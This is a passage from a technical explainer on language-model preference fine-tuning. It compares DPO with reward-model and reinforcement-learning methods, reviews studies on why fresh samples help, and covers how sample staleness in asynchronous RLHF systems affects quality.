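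Methods that sample from the policy need a weaker condition, local coverage, which requires the ratio to stay below a constant $C_\kappa$ only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\kappa$. Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, which teams can ensure by clipping or normalising them. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective then has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$. If $\kappa$ is set to that value, the shortfall is at most a constant times $C_\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Since $C_\kappa$ can't exceed $C$, this guarantee is never worse than DPO's and may be much better. Neither method gets new labels, so the difference comes from sampling and from the bound on the scores.

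Sampling matters because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. Half of the inventive policy's fresh answers contain an invented fact. Each of those contributes $\log(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.92$ to the average, so the penalty discourages them. DPO calculates probabilities only for the stored pair, so its loss can't reflect that invented answers have become more common.

The theorem's infinite penalty would be finite for a language model, because language models give every response at least a tiny probability. If the reference probability of the third response is $10^{-30}$ instead of zero, the 63% policy has a KL divergence of about 43, and the penalty is about four points at $\beta = 0.1$, which is still bad. The theorem also shows only that such policies are compatible with accurate scores on the data, not that DPO training tends to find them.

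The weaker condition isn't easy to satisfy either. With scores between $-5$ and $5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 100, which allows a policy to always give a response that the reference model gives with probability $10^{-43}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL divergence can still permit exponentially large ratios. So their result is a good reason to expect an advantage from sampling, but it can't be used to predict the size of that advantage.

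### HyPO: old labels with fresh samples

If the missing KL term is the problem, a team could add it to DPO. Song and colleagues do this in an algorithm called Hybrid Preference Optimization, or HyPO. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of stored comparisons and compute the DPO loss.
2. Generate new responses with the current policy, two per prompt in their summarisation runs.
3. Use the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for those responses to estimate the KL divergence.
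4. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence.

The new responses need no labels or reward model. In the three-response example, even a tiny $\lambda$ breaks the tie between solutions. The policy on the line closest to the reference model is roughly $(0.61, 0.15, 0.23)$, with a KL divergence of 0.15.

That policy invents facts slightly more often than the reference model did. The KL term keeps unjudged responses near their original frequency regardless of their quality. Training with a reward model that generalised well would have nearly eliminated the invented answers.

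On Reddit summaries, HyPO did better than DPO at both model sizes that Song and colleagues tried. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The smaller model's win rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each method, so the larger model's six-point gap is more convincing. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than ordinary DPO did when both were trained for five passes over the data instead of one. Both methods used $\beta = 0.05$, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger $\beta$ would have kept DPO as close.

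The results for general chat are weaker. Song and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained only its last four layers. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, HyPO left the original model's score almost unchanged (8.09, compared with 8.10), while DPO lowered it to 7.75. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. Some of that gain may come from the penalty on long responses in the chat version of HyPO rather than from the KL term.

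HyPO is much slower to train than DPO, taking four to five hours instead of one to two for summarisation, and 18 hours instead of three for chat. Its summaries were still worse than those from PPO in earlier work with a similar setup. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward function may generalise better, which would fit the three-response example.

### The case for fixed-dataset training

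The earliest comparisons favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human raters chose DPO over PPO in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. The reinforcement learning baselines may have been weak, though. On dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature that made a publicly available PPO model better than the pretrained Pythia 2.8B model they had started their DPO training from.

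Later experiments mostly favour methods that generate fresh samples, as the next section describes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* objects that many of these experiments compare reinforcement learning with DPO or its close relatives, so the results may reflect a weakness of those losses rather than a limit on what a model can learn from a fixed dataset. Several newer methods try to correct the loss.

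Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into two parts. The first raises or lowers the probability of each labelled response according to how often people preferred it. The second pulls the policy towards the reference model. This second part doesn't use the labels, so it could also be computed on unlabelled responses, but DPO computes it only on labelled ones. Guo and colleagues attribute the underdetermination to this restriction.

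Their method, PRO, treats all the unlabelled responses as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so calculating it takes almost no extra time. In the version for pairwise labels, PRO adds artificial ties between the hyper response and each labelled response. In the three-response example, this places the invented answer's implicit reward midway between those of the other two, which removes the freedom to move along the line.

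The lump of unlabelled responses is much less informative for real prompts. A labelled response of 100 tokens might have a probability of $10^{-40}$, so the lump contains practically all the probability both before and after training. PRO can then stop the two labelled responses from losing probability together, but it can't detect probability moving from a good unlabelled response to a bad one. Guo and colleagues accept this loss of detail because most unlabelled responses start out extremely unlikely.

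*Explicit Preference Optimization* proposes two losses, both called EXPO. The compositional version adds a penalty when the policy gives low probability to responses sampled from the reference model. A team can generate those responses once, before training, and doesn't need to label them. With a small penalty, the policy in the three-response example would converge to $(0.64, 0.16, 0.20)$.

However, such a penalty is weaker than one on fresh samples. Suppose half of a policy's probability moves to a response that the reference model gives with probability $10^{-30}$. Every other response becomes half as likely, so the penalty on the stored samples is only $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. The KL divergence on fresh samples would be about 34.

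EXPO's regression version is simpler and uses only the labelled pairs. It depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it can't distinguish the inventive policy from the cautious one any better than DPO can. Yet this version has the largest length-adjusted gain in the table below, so that gain can't come from better control of unjudged responses.

| Method | Starting model | Length-adjusted win rate, DPO → new method | Raw win rate, DPO → new method |
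|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, pairwise version | Mistral 7B | 18.4% → 20.2% | 19.8% → 19.6% |
| EXPO, regression version | Llama-3 8B | 16.7% → 20.3% | 14.6% → 14.6% |
| HyPO | Llama-3 8B Instruct | 28.4% → 30.7% | 30.9% → 32.2% |

These AlpacaEval 2 results come from different starting models and training setups, so the win rates aren't comparable and the gains over DPO are more useful. In length-adjusted win rate, the two fixed-dataset methods gained about as much as HyPO without generating any text during training, although only HyPO raised the raw win rate. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate near 20% is about 1.4 points, so a two-point gap is weak evidence for any of the three methods. PRO has clearer support on Anthropic's dialogues, where DPO's responses grew sharply longer and its win rate dropped as training continued, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady.

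*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. Roughly, KL averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses, and chi-squared averages the ratio. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 10% adds about 1.2 to the KL divergence but 10,000 to the average ratio. The chi-squared term therefore heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses, which a KL penalty can miss.

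*Explicit Preference Optimization* gives two further reasons to keep working on these methods. Training on a fixed dataset is still much simpler, which matters for prototypes and for teams with little computing power. A better loss also remains useful even if fresh samples are needed, because a team can generate new responses, have people or a model compare them, and apply the same loss again.

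## Why fresh samples help when the labels are the same

A team can train a policy directly on its old comparisons, or it can fit a reward model to them and use that model to score fresh responses from the policy. In most controlled experiments, the second method produces a better policy, even though it uses no new human judgments.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why that is puzzling. A reward model gets its information about preferences from the comparisons and from the language model it is initialized from, and DPO has access to both. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about the source but can't add any. Sampling from the policy doesn't add any either, because no person judges the samples.

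They also prove that, in an idealised case, both routes allow exactly the same policies. The proof assumes two conditions from the previous section, exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent the same scores as the policy, but it doesn't require the comparisons to cover every response. If several policies explain the labels equally well, both routes allow all of them. So the advantage of fresh samples must come from something the proof leaves out, such as differences in what the policy and the reward model can represent or learn easily, or the path that training takes.

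### A comparison with the same loss

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared offline and online fine-tuning on four public datasets: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model, which they call the golden preference model, on the human labels, then used it in place of human judges to relabel every pair of responses.

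In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online runs, a policy of the same size answered 32 prompts twice at each step, and the frozen preference model described earlier, fitted to the same pairs, picked the winners. Both kinds of run minimised the IPO loss,

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac12\right)^2.$$

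(This version is from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives a different constant.) Unlike DPO's loss, this loss has a finite target. With $\beta = 0.1$, it reaches zero when the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

The offline runs had better labels because the golden judge picked the winners directly, while the online runs relied on a smaller model that imitated the judge imperfectly. The researchers also tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths offline, but used only one setting online, which earlier work had tuned on summarisation.

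The researchers measured each policy's win rate against a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. A policy that moves further from its starting point can improve more but also over-optimise more, so they compared policies at the same KL divergence from that point. In both online and offline runs, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The online policies were generally better at a given KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Their lead was clearest on summaries and helpfulness.

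An online run and an offline run at equal distance can use different amounts of compute. Over 4,000 steps, the online run generates 256,000 responses and the offline run generates none. The experiments also used only training prompts, so they don't measure how either method does on new prompts.

### Five explanations

The online runs trained on a wider range of responses, which alone might explain their lead. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000 of them, and used them to train a new policy. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. But when they shuffled the pairs, keeping the same prompts, responses and winners, the new policy did little better overall than ordinary offline training.

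Variety alone therefore can't explain the gap on most of the tasks. Chat Arena was an exception, where the shuffled copy came close to the online result. In the original order, each pair contains responses that the policy could plausibly write at that point in training. After shuffling, a policy that has barely started training may get a pair from the end of the online run, with two responses it would almost never write. Light shuffling does little harm, as the next section explains.

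Offline training improved the starting model only slightly even when the data was much better. To test whether the stored responses had been too poor, Tang and colleagues replaced them with pairs from the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and had the golden model label these pairs. In theory, training on such pairs should produce a policy better than the one that generated them, but the proof requires that this policy could produce any response. The researchers suspect that this condition fails in practice.

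The loss suggests a simpler reason. Suppose both responses in a pair are excellent, but the starting model gives each a probability of $10^{-40}$. IPO reaches its target if the probability of the chosen response rises to about $10^{-38}$, but the policy will still practically never write it.

Offline training worked much better on responses similar to the starting model's own. It improved when at least one response in each pair came from that model, but widening the quality difference between the two responses didn't help by itself. The original datasets were also hard to beat. The team had fine-tuned the starting model on all the responses in them, both preferred and rejected, so it already wrote similar ones. A team that downloads comparisons of another model's responses may not have that advantage, and could see a larger gap between offline and online training.

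The third explanation concerns accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair. A DPO or IPO policy can do this through its implicit reward. On the stored pairs, the preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy in training, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, higher accuracy wasn't associated with better responses. The online policies produced better responses than the offline ones, yet their accuracy on the stored pairs stayed just below the 50% expected from guessing.

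This shows that making an offline policy better at judging responses is unlikely to make it better at writing them. The preference model's accuracy could still matter, since that model picks the preferred responses in the online runs. It is more accurate than the policies, which may well be part of the reason that fresh samples help.

Tang and colleagues also found that the probability of the winning responses in the stored data fell in every kind of run, and fell most in the offline ones. A loss on pairs of responses allows this because it depends only on their relative probability. The lost probability goes to other responses, which get no feedback in offline training. In an online run, a response that becomes common is soon sampled, and the preference model compares it with another.

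In a fourth test, the researchers examined whether the gap comes from losses that push one response down. They switched to a best-of-2 loss, which ignores the rejected response and trains the policy to imitate the chosen one. Fresh samples still gave better results on two of the three reported tasks. On the third, Chat Arena, the offline policies did about as well as the online ones, and slightly better at large distances.

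With this loss, the shuffled copy matched the online run, so the order of the responses mattered little. That makes sense if the problem with shuffling is that good responses start out extremely unlikely. Imitation raises a response's probability however small it is, while a loss on pairs can fall without either response becoming likely.

Larger models might not need fresh samples, so the team also tested policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same small preference model. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly as the policies grew. The shuffled copy caught up much faster on two of three tasks, so variety may explain more of the gap for larger policies. It is hard to attribute the trend to size alone, because the larger policies also trained for fewer steps on smaller batches. All of the policies were T5 models, a design from 2020, so results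 from even the largest are weak evidence about current systems.

### Judging may be simpler than writing

Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is fundamentally important, but Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how fresh samples help when their labels come from the old data. They ran their own comparison of offline and online fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and the DPO loss for both methods.

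For the route with fresh samples, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and a reward model ranked them. The top and bottom summaries became a training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human-written ones, and the win rates are averages over three runs:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the stored comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
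| DPO, two passes over the stored comparisons | 52.2% | not reported |
| Fresh samples from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the stored comparisons, then fresh samples from that policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of updates from the same starting model, fresh samples added about six points at both model sizes. For the smaller model, a second pass over the stored comparisons raised DPO's win rate by 2.5 points, while a pass over fresh samples raised it by 9.6. The reward model could apparently still improve a policy that had already trained on the same labels.

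However, each fresh pair consisted of the best and worst of 25 summaries, whereas the stored pairs had no such selection. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of many responses rather than from sampling the current policy.

Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations. If fresh samples helped by making the optimisation easier, more of them should help further, but nearly tripling the prompts raised the win rates by only about half a point. The coverage argument from the previous section also seems incomplete to them, because HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, doesn't fully close the gap, and both routes in their own runs used the same kind of penalty.

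To test whether reward models make better use of varied data, they also replaced the original comparisons with pairs of the starting model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. DPO reached 56.8% on this narrower data. Training on fresh samples from the starting model reached 58.8%, and a further round from the DPO policy reached 65.2%. Fresh samples still helped, so their advantage doesn't depend on varied data.

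When the stored pairs came from the starting model, fresh samples from that model added two points instead of six. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that data close to the starting model helps offline training. The larger advantage returned in the next round, once the policy had moved away from the stored pairs.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a reply is often simpler than generating one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. Suppose people care only whether a reply states the price. A reward model has to detect a price in a finished reply, but a policy has to choose every word so that the price eventually appears. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a modest number of comparisons may be enough for the reward model to learn its rule. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to follow that rule, which takes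 computing time but no more labels.

The two-stage route therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Consistent with the data processing inequality, the labels contain no more information than before, but there are fewer candidates to distinguish. In the simplest textbook setting, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so narrowing the search from $2^{100}$ policies to $2^{20}$ would cut the number of labels needed to a fifth.

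A comparison of three reward models with the same underlying network gave some support to this. At 1.4 billion parameters, an ordinary reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593 on held-out comparisons, where guessing gives 0.5. A model whose score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, like a policy's, reached 0.567, and DPO's implicit reward reached 0.526. The order was the same at 2.8 billion parameters. The better-fitting models also picked better summaries from large sets of candidates.

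A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model worked about as well for selecting among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries as a reward model of the policy's own size, which suggests that a small reward model is adequate for this task. But keeping the best of 25 summaries is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation, so a larger one might still help in a long training run.

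Swamy and colleagues also looked for tasks where their explanation predicts no gain. One was writing two-word summaries, where generating a summary is hardly more complicated than judging one. DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further round with fresh samples reached 23.2%.

In the other task, the true score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary that the policy has no access to. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could write the ideal response immediately. DPO scored 0.354, a further round with fresh samples scored 0.352, and a second pass of DPO scored 0.358.

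Both results fit the prediction, but they also fit other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word responses than full summaries, so a dataset can cover them much better, and the coverage argument would also predict a small gap. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model can't learn the true score without the hidden summaries, and a poor reward model would be little use under any explanation. A more telling test would use long responses, good coverage and a score that is complicated but learnable. The researchers expect a larger advantage on longer tasks, such as conversations with many turns, but didn't test this.

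### Which model is the weaker one

A separate reward model can also make things worse. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the reward model and the policy can represent the same scores. It examines which method performs better, given unlimited comparisons, when one of the two models cannot represent the truth.

A small example shows the pattern. The reference model gives a helpful, an evasive and a dangerous answer equally often. Their true scores are 1, 0 and −9, and $\beta = 1$. A limited policy can't tell the helpful answer from the dangerous one, so it must give them equal probability. A limited reward model must give them equal scores. The table shows how often each trained policy gives the dangerous answer:

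| Limited model | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Policy only | 1.8% | 27% |
| Reward model only | 27% | 0.003% |
| Both | 27% | 27% |

When only the policy is limited, the reward model still learns all three scores. Reinforcement learning averages the helpful answer's score of 1 and the dangerous answer's −9 to get −4, so the policy avoids both. DPO instead averages their win rates against the evasive answer, which are 73% and 0.01%. The average is 37%, which corresponds to a shared score of only −0.55. A win rate can't fall below zero, so the DPO loss barely reflects how bad the dangerous answer is.

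When only the reward model is limited, DPO does better than reinforcement learning. The reward model has to give the two answers the same score, −0.55, and reinforcement learning optimises the policy against these incorrect scores. DPO finds the right policy because it doesn't use the limited reward model. Shi and colleagues prove the general version of each case. If both models are limited in different ways, either method can do better.

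They also prove that online DPO sometimes beats both methods when the two models have the same limits. But they define online DPO as labeling each fresh pair with people's true preferences, so it gets new labels as well as new samples. The result therefore doesn't help explain a gain from old labels alone.

Their analysis of limited data does bear on that question. They write DPO's target for each token in terms of a quantity $q$, which equals the reward at the last token. Before that, it satisfies

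$$q(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{q(y_{t+1})/\beta}\right].$$

The target therefore depends on everything the reference model might write next. In the price example, a DPO policy has to learn how likely the reference model is, after each word, to state the price later. This makes the target complicated even though the reward is simple, much as Swamy and colleagues suppose.

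Shi and colleagues prove that this increases the number of labels needed in a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, but DPO's can shrink no faster than $d/n$. If $d$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 50, DPO needs about three times as many comparisons as the reward model to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

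The fast rate requires the reward model to use only $k$ features, and finding the best $k$ is generally too slow to compute. The proven rate for an efficient method is only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies when $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more. At a million comparisons, the efficient method's guarantee is about 0.019 and DPO's rate is 0.001, so the guarantee no longer shows an advantage for the reward model. The theorem shows that the labels contain enough information to learn a simple reward, but not that ordinary training would learn it.

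Their experiments give more direct evidence, but on a small scale. They used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and treated another model's scores as the ground truth. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO did, and the difference was larger when there were fewer comparisons.

They limited the models by freezing parts of the networks. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but lost when only the reward model was limited or when both were. They attribute the loss with both limited to an especially weak reward model. Online DPO may have had better labels in these runs, for the reason given above.

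Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Razin and colleagues in which DPO also learned rewards less well with newer models (Gemma 2, Qwen and Llama). They suggest that DPO beat PPO in one early experiment because the reward model was weak. Rafailov and colleagues had started that reward model from GPT-2 Large and trained it for only three passes over the data.

### When fresh samples make little difference

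Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh samples matter most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses, so training has to change it a lot. They tested this with artificial rewards based on length, which let them check the true score throughout training.

In one task, shorter responses were always better, so an empty response was ideal. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the starting model already tended to produce. The researchers trained policies with PPO and varied how many responses the policy generated at a time, from 64 to 256, but always used 64 per update. With batches of 256, some responses were three updates old when the policy trained on them.

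Fresher samples clearly helped when the policy had to learn to be brief, but made no significant difference when the target was the average length. In a third task, short responses were again better, but 95% of the labelled responses had been cut short, so the comparisons poorly matched what the starting model wrote. Fresher samples helped there too, and the learned reward rose much faster with them.

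All these runs used fresh samples to some degree, so the experiment measures the benefit of slightly fresher samples, not the full gap with a fixed dataset. In a more realistic test with Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, fresher samples also led to higher true scores for both algorithms tested.

Tajwar and colleagues found that lowering the probability of poor responses also helps, and that this benefit adds to the benefit of fresh samples. Reinforcement learning and DPO-style losses can shift probability faster by concentrating it on a few good responses, while methods that only imitate good responses push to make all of them likely.

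On Chat Arena, offline training did nearly as well as online training, and simple imitation was enough. This may be because the starting model already wrote responses close to the best in that dataset, so training didn't have to change it much. Tang and colleagues didn't measure this, so it is a guess.

Fresh samples can also substitute for some stored data. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on either 10,000 or 100,000 stored comparisons. They then continued training the 10,000-comparison policy on fresh pairs. For each prompt, the policy wrote five responses, and a separate model, Pair-RM, picked the best and worst.

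| Training | Win rate on difficult chat prompts | Average on knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 54.67 |
| 10,000 stored comparisons | 12.7% | 55.31 |
| 100,000 stored comparisons | 14.9% | 55.96 |
| 10,000 stored, then 1,000 fresh pairs | 12.7% | 55.32 |
| 10,000 stored, then 5,000 fresh pairs | 13.4% | 55.31 |
| 10,000 stored, then 10,000 fresh pairs | 14.6% | 55.32 |

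On the chat prompts, 10,000 fresh pairs made up for about 90,000 stored ones. Only the larger dataset improved knowledge and reasoning. With 500 prompts in the chat test, a win rate near 14% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain from 12.7% to 14.6% could be partly luck.

The labels also differed. Pair-RM was a ready-made judge that hadn't been trained only on the 10,000 stored comparisons, so it could add information about preferences that they don't contain. The fresh pairs also used general chat prompts, while more than a quarter of the stored comparisons were between Reddit summaries. For a team that already has a good judge, generating 50,000 responses is probably much cheaper than buying 90,000 human comparisons at a dollar each. A team with only its own 10,000 comparisons would have to train the judge on those, and Yu and colleagues didn't test how well that works.

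## How old the samples can be before quality falls

Training on recent samples takes fewer resources if the samples can be a few updates old. A sample's age is the number of policy updates between generating the response and training on it. Every sample has age zero in a fully online system, while samples in a fixed dataset get one update older at every training step.

In most systems, age depends on how often the trainer copies its new weights to the generating model, and on how long a finished batch waits before training. If the trainer copies its weights every $m$ updates and each batch waits for $n$ updates, then the age of batch number $l$, counting from zero, is

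$$(l \bmod m) + n,$$

as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) sets out. With $m = 4$ and no waiting, the ages run 0, 1, 2, 3 and start again. With $m = 1$ and a wait of four updates, every batch has age four. The average age is $(m-1)/2 + n$, so a system that refreshes its generator every 100 updates and has no queue trains on samples that are 49.5 updates old on average.

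### Why developers let samples age

A language model generates a response one token at a time, but training can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, so the two jobs need different software to run well. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that with a 7-billion-parameter model, a library built for generation produced short responses 12 times as fast as a popular training library. Many teams therefore run generation and training on separate processors. But if each update has to finish before the policy generates the next batch, one group of processors or the other is always idle.

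Their chatbot experiment shows how much time this wastes. One processor generated responses and seven trained the policy. Generating a batch took 21 seconds and training on it took 33.

| | One after the other | At the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Time per update | 54 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Idle processor time | 42% | 5% |
| Time for 233 updates | 210 minutes | 128 minutes |
| Age of each sample | 0 updates | 1 update |

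In asynchronous training, shown in the right-hand column, the generator writes the next batch while the trainer works on the previous one, so every sample is one update old. The actual run took 39 seconds per update, slower than the ideal, because the two processes interfered with each other and copying the weights took time.

Long responses increase the age of the samples further. The chatbot's responses averaged about 290 tokens but could be as long as 1,024. If all the responses in a batch start together and tokens are generated at a constant speed, a response of average length finishes in 28% of the time a 1,024-token response takes. A system that waits for the longest response leaves much of its generating capacity unused towards the end of each batch.

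If training doesn't wait for every response to finish, the policy changes while some are still being written. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the age a response gains during generation from the age it gains in the queue. If each update takes 33 seconds, a response that takes 100 seconds to write is three updates old when it is finished and five updates old after another 66 seconds in the queue.

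Asynchronous systems are now common. Apple built one for RLHF, in which several generators write and score responses while a separate process updates the policy. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that it performed about as well as an earlier synchronous system with 37.5% fewer devices and 75% less computing time. Some of that saving may come from other improvements, since Apple was comparing two generations of its software. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), built for long tasks in which a model uses tools, had up to 8,576 processors for generation and 1,920 for training. With more than four processors generating for each one training, waiting for the slowest response would leave many of them idle.

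### Early tests of older samples

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of age indirectly, by varying how thoroughly they shuffled the saved pairs from their online run. A policy trained on lightly shuffled pairs was about as good as the online one at the same KL divergence, but its quality dropped when the pairs were shuffled more.

This shows how quality changes with sample age, but not how many updates old a sample can be before quality falls. Shuffling also differs from ageing because it moves some pairs earlier in training, so the policy trains on responses from a later version of itself.

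Noukhovitch and colleagues directly measured the effect of sample age on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against a frozen reward model and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. The policy generated $N$ batches at a time and then made one update on each, so the last batch was $N - 1$ updates old when it was used. Every run had 256 updates, so at $N = 64$ the policy generated new responses only four times.

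With PPO, the win rate fell as $N$ rose, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $N$, though $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ differed little. All the runs followed about the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, but those with older samples moved along it more slowly. Older samples seem to have made each update less productive without making the policy worse at a given KL divergence. A longer run might recover some of the loss, but it would use up some of the time saved.

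The choice of loss made a large difference. PPO did best with completely fresh samples but got much worse as they aged. RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning method that uses the average score of other responses as a baseline, also got much worse. Online DPO, where the reward model picks the better of two new responses, tolerated old samples best and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$.

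Online DPO may tolerate older samples better because it sees two responses per prompt, while the other methods see one. To check this, Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate the better of two responses it had written. That policy also got worse as the samples got older, so they suggest that the contrast between a good response and a bad one helps online DPO.

The result for imitation seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that the order of the data hardly matters when a policy imitates the better of two responses. This is probably because their shuffled data included responses from the end of the run, when the policy was at its best. In an ordinary run, old samples come only from earlier and usually weaker policies, so the policy has worse responses to imitate.

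Larger policies lost less quality when trained on older samples. With 410 million parameters, the runs at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$ ended far from the best result, but with 2.8 billion, even the run at $N = 64$ came close to it. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but didn't make the policy less sensitive to the age of the samples.

The researchers then ran a truly asynchronous system, in which samples were one update old. On summaries, it matched the synchronous system at all three policy sizes and was 25% faster at 2.8 billion parameters. That figure overstates the benefit of asynchrony, because the synchronous runs generated text with the slow training library. The chatbot comparison is fairer because both versions used the fast library. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B, both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o. The asynchronous version cut the running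 time from 230 minutes to 142 (38%) according to one table in the paper, and from 213 to 154 (28%) according to another. With PPO, the synchronous version won 53.0% of comparisons and the asynchronous one 52.6%.

To save more time when training was the slower job, the team used the idle generator to write four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and worst. The policy reached the same win rate in half as many updates, and 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous system, but it had moved further from the reference model.

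### Corrections for old samples

PPO and similar methods estimate how to change the policy from responses that they assume the current policy wrote. If an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote them, a team can multiply each response's contribution by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This ratio is called an importance weight. A response that the current policy would write half as often as the old one did counts half as much, which makes the estimate correct on average again. Like the reweighting of old labels described earlier, this reduces the effective sample size. If the log-probability of each token has shifted independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, and responses are 290 tokens long, a batch of 512 responses has an effective sample size of about 250. If the shifts are twice as large, it is about 28.

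Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few responses with very large weights dominated the updates in asynchronous training on mathematics, reasoning and tool use. A falling effective sample size reliably predicted noisy updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, so the policy moves less on unreliable estimates.

PPO limits the weights by clipping them. If $A$ is how much better a response scored than expected, PPO maximises

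$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a good response with $A = 1$. Once the response has become more than 1.2 times as likely as when the old policy wrote it, the expression stays at 1.2 and the response stops affecting the update. A bad response stops having an effect once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. But if a bad response has become more likely, the update still pushes it down at full strength. Clipping thus stops the policy from reacting again and again to the same old evidence, but it also means that many of the oldest samples teach the policy nothing.

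In practice, PPO calculates a separate ratio for each token, which is more stable than one ratio for the whole response. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* points out that the usual proof for this version requires a separate value of $A$ for each token. GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt, uses one value for the whole response, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

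Ratios and clipping only partly correct for old samples. The PPO and RLOO runs by Noukhovitch and colleagues used them and still lost much of their quality with older samples. DPO's loss needs no such ratio, because it compares two given responses and doesn't depend on which model generated them. DPO still loses some quality as its pairs age, because more of them contain responses that the policy no longer produces.

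Other systems control which samples reach the trainer:

- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule for long responses that several versions of the policy wrote in turn. The system keeps a response only if a large enough share of its tokens is recent, and the older tokens at the start don't count towards the loss.
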